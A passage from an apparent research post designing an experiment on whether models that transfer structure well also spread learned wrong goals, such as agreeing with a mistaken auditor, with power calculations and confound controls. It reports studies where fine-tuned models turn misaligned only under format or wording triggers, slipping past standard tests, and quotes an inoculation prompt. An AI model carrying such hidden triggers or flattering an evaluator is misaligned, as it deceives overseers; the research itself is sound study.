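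The increases need to be compared with changes in a second copy of the model, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits separately and measured the effect on the other traits. They also trained copies on neutral data, which in Qwen3.5-9B shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover from the trait training. In the auditor experiment, the second copy would train on the same questions with an auditor who gives no opinion.

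To get the transfer score, researchers would train a fresh copy of each model on a procedure in one setting and use a crossed design to measure how much shared structure helps when the surface differs. The procedures should not involve graders or opinions, or the two scores would partly measure the same thing.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A model can score low on goal spread for two reasons. It may never have learned to agree with the auditor, or it may have learned to do so only in accounting. The three hypotheses differ on these two steps, learning the behavior and spreading it to other domains. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for models that transfer structure unusually well for their general ability.

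| Hypothesis | Agrees with a mistaken auditor | Share of this habit that reaches gardening | Correlation between transfer and goal-spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer spreads wrong goals | About as often as other models | Larger | Positive |
| Transfer helps find the intended goal | Less often | About the same | Negative |
| General ability explains the link | About as often | About the same | None |

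The first two effects could also cancel out. Suppose one model shows a 60-point increase in accounting and a third of it transfers to gardening, while a model that transfers better shows a 30-point increase and two thirds of it transfers. Both then show a 20-point increase in gardening. Someone who saw only the final column would think that transfer makes no difference, so researchers should report both steps.

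If the auditor is right in every training example, the data contain no evidence against the wrong goal, even for a model that abstracts well. A second version of the experiment could make the auditor wrong in 2% of the training questions, the share that was enough in CoinRun. If the hopeful hypothesis is right, models with better transfer would make more use of these few examples.

### How many models would it take?

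The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

Here artanh r is the z used earlier in the margin of error for a correlation. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation (80% power). For r = 0.5, artanh r is 0.549, so n = (2.80/0.549)² + 3 ≈ 29.

| True correlation | Independent models needed |
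|---|---|
| 0.67 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment across 13 models. A study with 13 models would have only about a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

Noisy scores further raise the number of models needed. If repeat measurements of each score correlate at only 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35, and the study will need about 62. Noise is a realistic worry, since a second training run sometimes changed whether Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned.

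These figures assume that each model provides separate evidence. Models from one family usually share much of their training data, their design and their safety training, and a base model and its instruction-tuned version even start from the same weights. Schreiber and Goldstein's sample contained GPT-4o and 12 models from only four other families. If a sample of n models has m from each family, the effective number is roughly

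n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between members of the same family on the two scores. With 30 models in six families of five, and both correlations at 0.7, the effective number is 30/2.96, or about 10. There may not be 29 families of capable models whose weights are open to researchers, so this version of the experiment might detect only a strong link.

### Holding general ability constant

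General ability could produce a correlation even among independent models. Suppose the transfer and goal-spread scores correlate at 0.5, and general ability correlates at 0.7 with the first and 0.6 with the second. The correlation that remains after accounting for ability is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.14

Most of the apparent link would then come from ability. Adjusting for ability can also remove part of the effect the study was looking for, because scores on ordinary ability tests may themselves depend on structural transfer.

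Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, applied a similar adjustment within single training runs. They fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested saved copies from each run on seven unfamiliar datasets. They then checked whether a copy that did better than expected on one dataset, given its score on the original task, also did better than expected on another. They found no consistent pattern, and adjusted scores on the same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

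A direct test would therefore need more than one transfer test and more than one pair of goals. Hunter and colleagues' results also support this. They found that the side effects of fine-tuning in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two models, which means that much of what a study measures may depend on its training data and not on the model.

### Changing transfer within one model

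A stronger experiment would vary how well copies of one model transfer structure across domains, then test whether the copies that transfer it better also generalize their goals more widely. The copies would have the same architecture and later training, so differences between model families couldn't explain the result.

In the small networks that Minegishi and colleagues trained, the number of relations and the weight decay determined whether analogy appeared. For language models, one could add abstract data early in pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used data generated by simple algorithms and formal languages, which has structure but almost no meaning. Starting with as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of such data improved pretraining on ordinary text, code and mathematics in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

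Researchers could give half the copies this data and the other half a scrambled version, then check that the first half transferred better before putting all the copies through the auditor training. About eight copies in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 standard deviations in goal spread. Hu and colleagues used the same logic when they compared masked metaphors with randomly masked words.

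The abstract data might also make the models better at everything, so the two groups would need to match on ordinary benchmarks. They should also match on loss in the auditor training, because Zhang and colleagues usually saw worse behaviour outside the training topic as training loss fell.

Pretraining data can affect how far misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained models on artificial tasks that had a normal and a "misaligned" version, then trained them on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. When pretraining had included more of the misaligned version, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the training domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 on a hard task. But this experiment changed how familiar the models were with the bad behaviour, and may not have changed their general ability to transfer structure.

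A test could also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, by Wen, Wu and colleagues, found that nearby checkpoints can generalize very differently. In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic problems whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout.

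Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code also varied sharply between checkpoints. Running the auditor experiment on a few dozen checkpoints with nearly equal general ability would show whether goals generalize further in those that transfer structure better.

One comparison by Wen and colleagues slightly favours the hopeful hypothesis. They chose two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that did well across their tests and one that did badly. After the same further training, the first was better at carrying mathematical training over to science questions and at resisting attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. But this is only one pair of checkpoints, and resisting an attack is different from finding the intended goal.

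Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so 30 checkpoints are not 30 independent models. A checkpoint that generalized well on one dataset also often did badly on another. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation in how well checkpoints generalized was only 0.43.

### When the format hides the behaviour

A model may also tie what it learns to the format of its training data. If the test then uses a different format, the behaviour disappears and the goal seems not to have generalised.

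In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate on the same questions was 25.0%. A standard test without that prompt would have missed almost all of the misalignment.

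Inoculation prompting creates a similar problem. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples and leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to reduce the pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour generally. The method greatly reduces misalignment on standard tests, but *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that related prompts could bring it back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

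The trigger can depend on wording more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model almost never called itself Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it, and it often did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Similarly, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating a prompt that contained an invented word often still produced misaligned answers, although the results varied widely between training runs.

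The effect also weakens some earlier evidence that models respond to the relation between user and assistant. Presenting the insecure code in the training data as material for a security course had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. With the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for a copy trained on secure code. In GPT-4o trained on the insecure code, the rate was 0.3%.

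In the auditor experiment, changing the test format could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A agrees with the mistaken gardening examiner 40% of the time in the training format and 5% in a new format, while model B agrees 25% of the time in the training format and 20% in the new one. A test in the training format would suggest that the wrong goal spread further in A, and a test in the new format would suggest that it spread further in B.

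To control for format, researchers would add it as another factor in the crossed design, asking every kind of test question in both the training format and a new one. They would do the same with the copy whose auditor gave no opinion. They could also train further copies on questions in many formats, so that no single layout or phrase always accompanied the auditor's opinion. If these copies showed the goal on gardening questions in new formats too, the original copies had probably tied it to the format. If they still showed it only on accounting questions, format would be a much less likely explanation.
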